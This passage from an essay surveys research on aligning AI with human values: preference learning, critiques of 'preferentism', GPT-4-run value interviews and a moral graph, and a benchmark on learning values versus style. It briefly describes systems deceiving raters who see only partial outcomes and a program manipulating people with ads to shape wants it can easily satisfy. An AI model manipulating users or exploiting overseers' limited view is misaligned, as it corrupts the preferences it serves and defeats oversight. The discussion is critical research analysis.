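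Asking people to compare outcomes leaves similar gaps if they can't see everything that matters. Someone who sees only a clean kitchen, for instance, can't tell whether a robot froze the leftovers or threw them out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a case where people's comparisons are consistent with a goal that ranks the worst outcome best.

Another problem arises when a system influences the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a program could show someone manipulative advertisements and then infer from her purchases that she really likes the product. In their model, such a program can even do better by its own standard by pushing people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

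### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as values. They use the term "preferentism" for four ideas: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents should do so, that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

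One of their objections is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, which a list of preferences leaves out. Suppose two people prefer soup to a takeaway, one because she hates waste and the other because he likes soup. A shopping assistant with data on only this preference can't predict which of them would object to a cheap offer on more bread than they can eat. A list covering every possible offer might show the difference, but nobody can collect one, and preferences also change over time.

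Another objection is that people can't always weigh everything on one scale, as a single measure of utility requires. A host may be unable to say how many kilos of leftovers would be as bad as one hungry guest, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think this makes her irrational. They add that developers confuse judgements about one norm with overall preferences. For example, a rater who says which of two menus is less wasteful hasn't said which one she would choose.

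"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than people's preferences. Everyone affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. This would avoid some of the difficulties of defining what a person would want under ideal conditions. But people can publicly agree to a norm that most of them privately reject. For example, ten dinner guests who all clear their plates for fear of looking wasteful might well vote for an assistant that criticises people for leaving food, even if most of them privately see nothing wrong with it.

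Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% used principles. They also found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

The figure for preferences is probably too high for the field as a whole, because Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite four influential works on training models with human preferences. Their classifications are also uncertain. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, compared with the 67% expected if each reader had answered "no" at random for 79% of papers.

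### Can a chatbot interview people about their values?

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to elicit values directly. They think written principles are usually too vague to guide a chatbot, even when the public helps choose them. One such principle was "Choose the response that has the most good qualities."

The 2024 paper "What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and don't regard as merely a means to something else. It identifies these criteria by what people pay attention to when they choose, much as Edelman had proposed in 2021. GPT-4, a language model, interviewed 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, about how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions, including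 one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 might ask what good thing the slogan protected, when they had acted on that value, or whom they admired for doing so. It then wrote a "values card" listing what a person with that value looks for when choosing.

Participants also read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. The researchers combined the judgements into a "moral graph" of 85 values, in which a value ranks highly if people think it improves on other highly ranked values. "Informed Autonomy", the value mentioned most often by participants with experience of considering an abortion, rose towards the top as more people took part, whereas it would have slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

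About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. They also rated the process more highly than similar groups rated an online vote on principles. But people can like a description because it flatters them, and nobody checked whether participants acted on the values described on their cards.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that social pressure has less effect on the cards, because people learn what to look for only by regularly acting on a value. This seems too optimistic. A man who saves leftovers only when his sister visits could probably describe what she looks for, because he has watched her do it for years. Participants were also saying how a chatbot should advise somebody else, so their answers may reflect norms about good advice rather than the values they live by. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which presented each change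 as a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have influenced the votes.

One result is especially ambiguous. When participants chose which values were wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, but we would also expect it if many cards gave agreeable advice that fits almost anything.

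The interviews may therefore partly collect well-phrased norms. One test would be to interview people about food waste, some alone and some with a relative listening, and compare their cards with what is in their bins. It was also unclear in 2024 how well the values would work in practice, because the researchers were still training a model on a larger moral graph.

### Learning the value or the style

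A model may draw the wrong conclusion even from accurate evidence of someone's values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn a value or a surface feature that happens to accompany it.

Suppose a user repeatedly chooses a thrifty meal plan written in formal language over a generous one written in casual language. She may care about thrift, formality or both. The test then swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether she would choose a thrifty plan in casual language or a generous one in formal language. It will predict the thrifty plan if it has learned the value and the generous plan if it has learned the style.

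The benchmark does this with values such as justice and not harming others. Models saw 5, 20 or 40 examples of an invented user's choices before each of 12,000 test questions. On average, the nine models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they were mostly following the style. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling models to go by the value helped somewhat but left them below 50%. Newer models may do better.

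However, the examples fit both explanations equally well, so they can't show that the value is the right answer. That depends on the normative assumption that people care more about justice than about formal language. Most people would probably share this assumption, and human raters could usually tell the deep values from the shallow features. But some features aren't obviously shallow. For example, a lawyer might have good reasons to care whether a tool adapts to its user or always works the same way.

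A "deep" value in this benchmark also needn't be one the user has thought through. Ashkinaze and colleagues compare deep values to Frankfurt's second-order desires, but their list includes conformity and tradition, and the invented users never reflect on their values. A model could get a perfect score by learning norms that its user would drop if her friends did.

The same design could test for borrowed norms if it paired thrift with approval instead of formality. In the examples, the user would always choose the thrifty plan, and her friends would always approve. The test would then offer her a thrifty plan that her friends would find stingy and a generous one that they would admire. The examples don't show which she would choose, so a sensible assistant would ask her, or wait to see what she orders when her friends won't find out.
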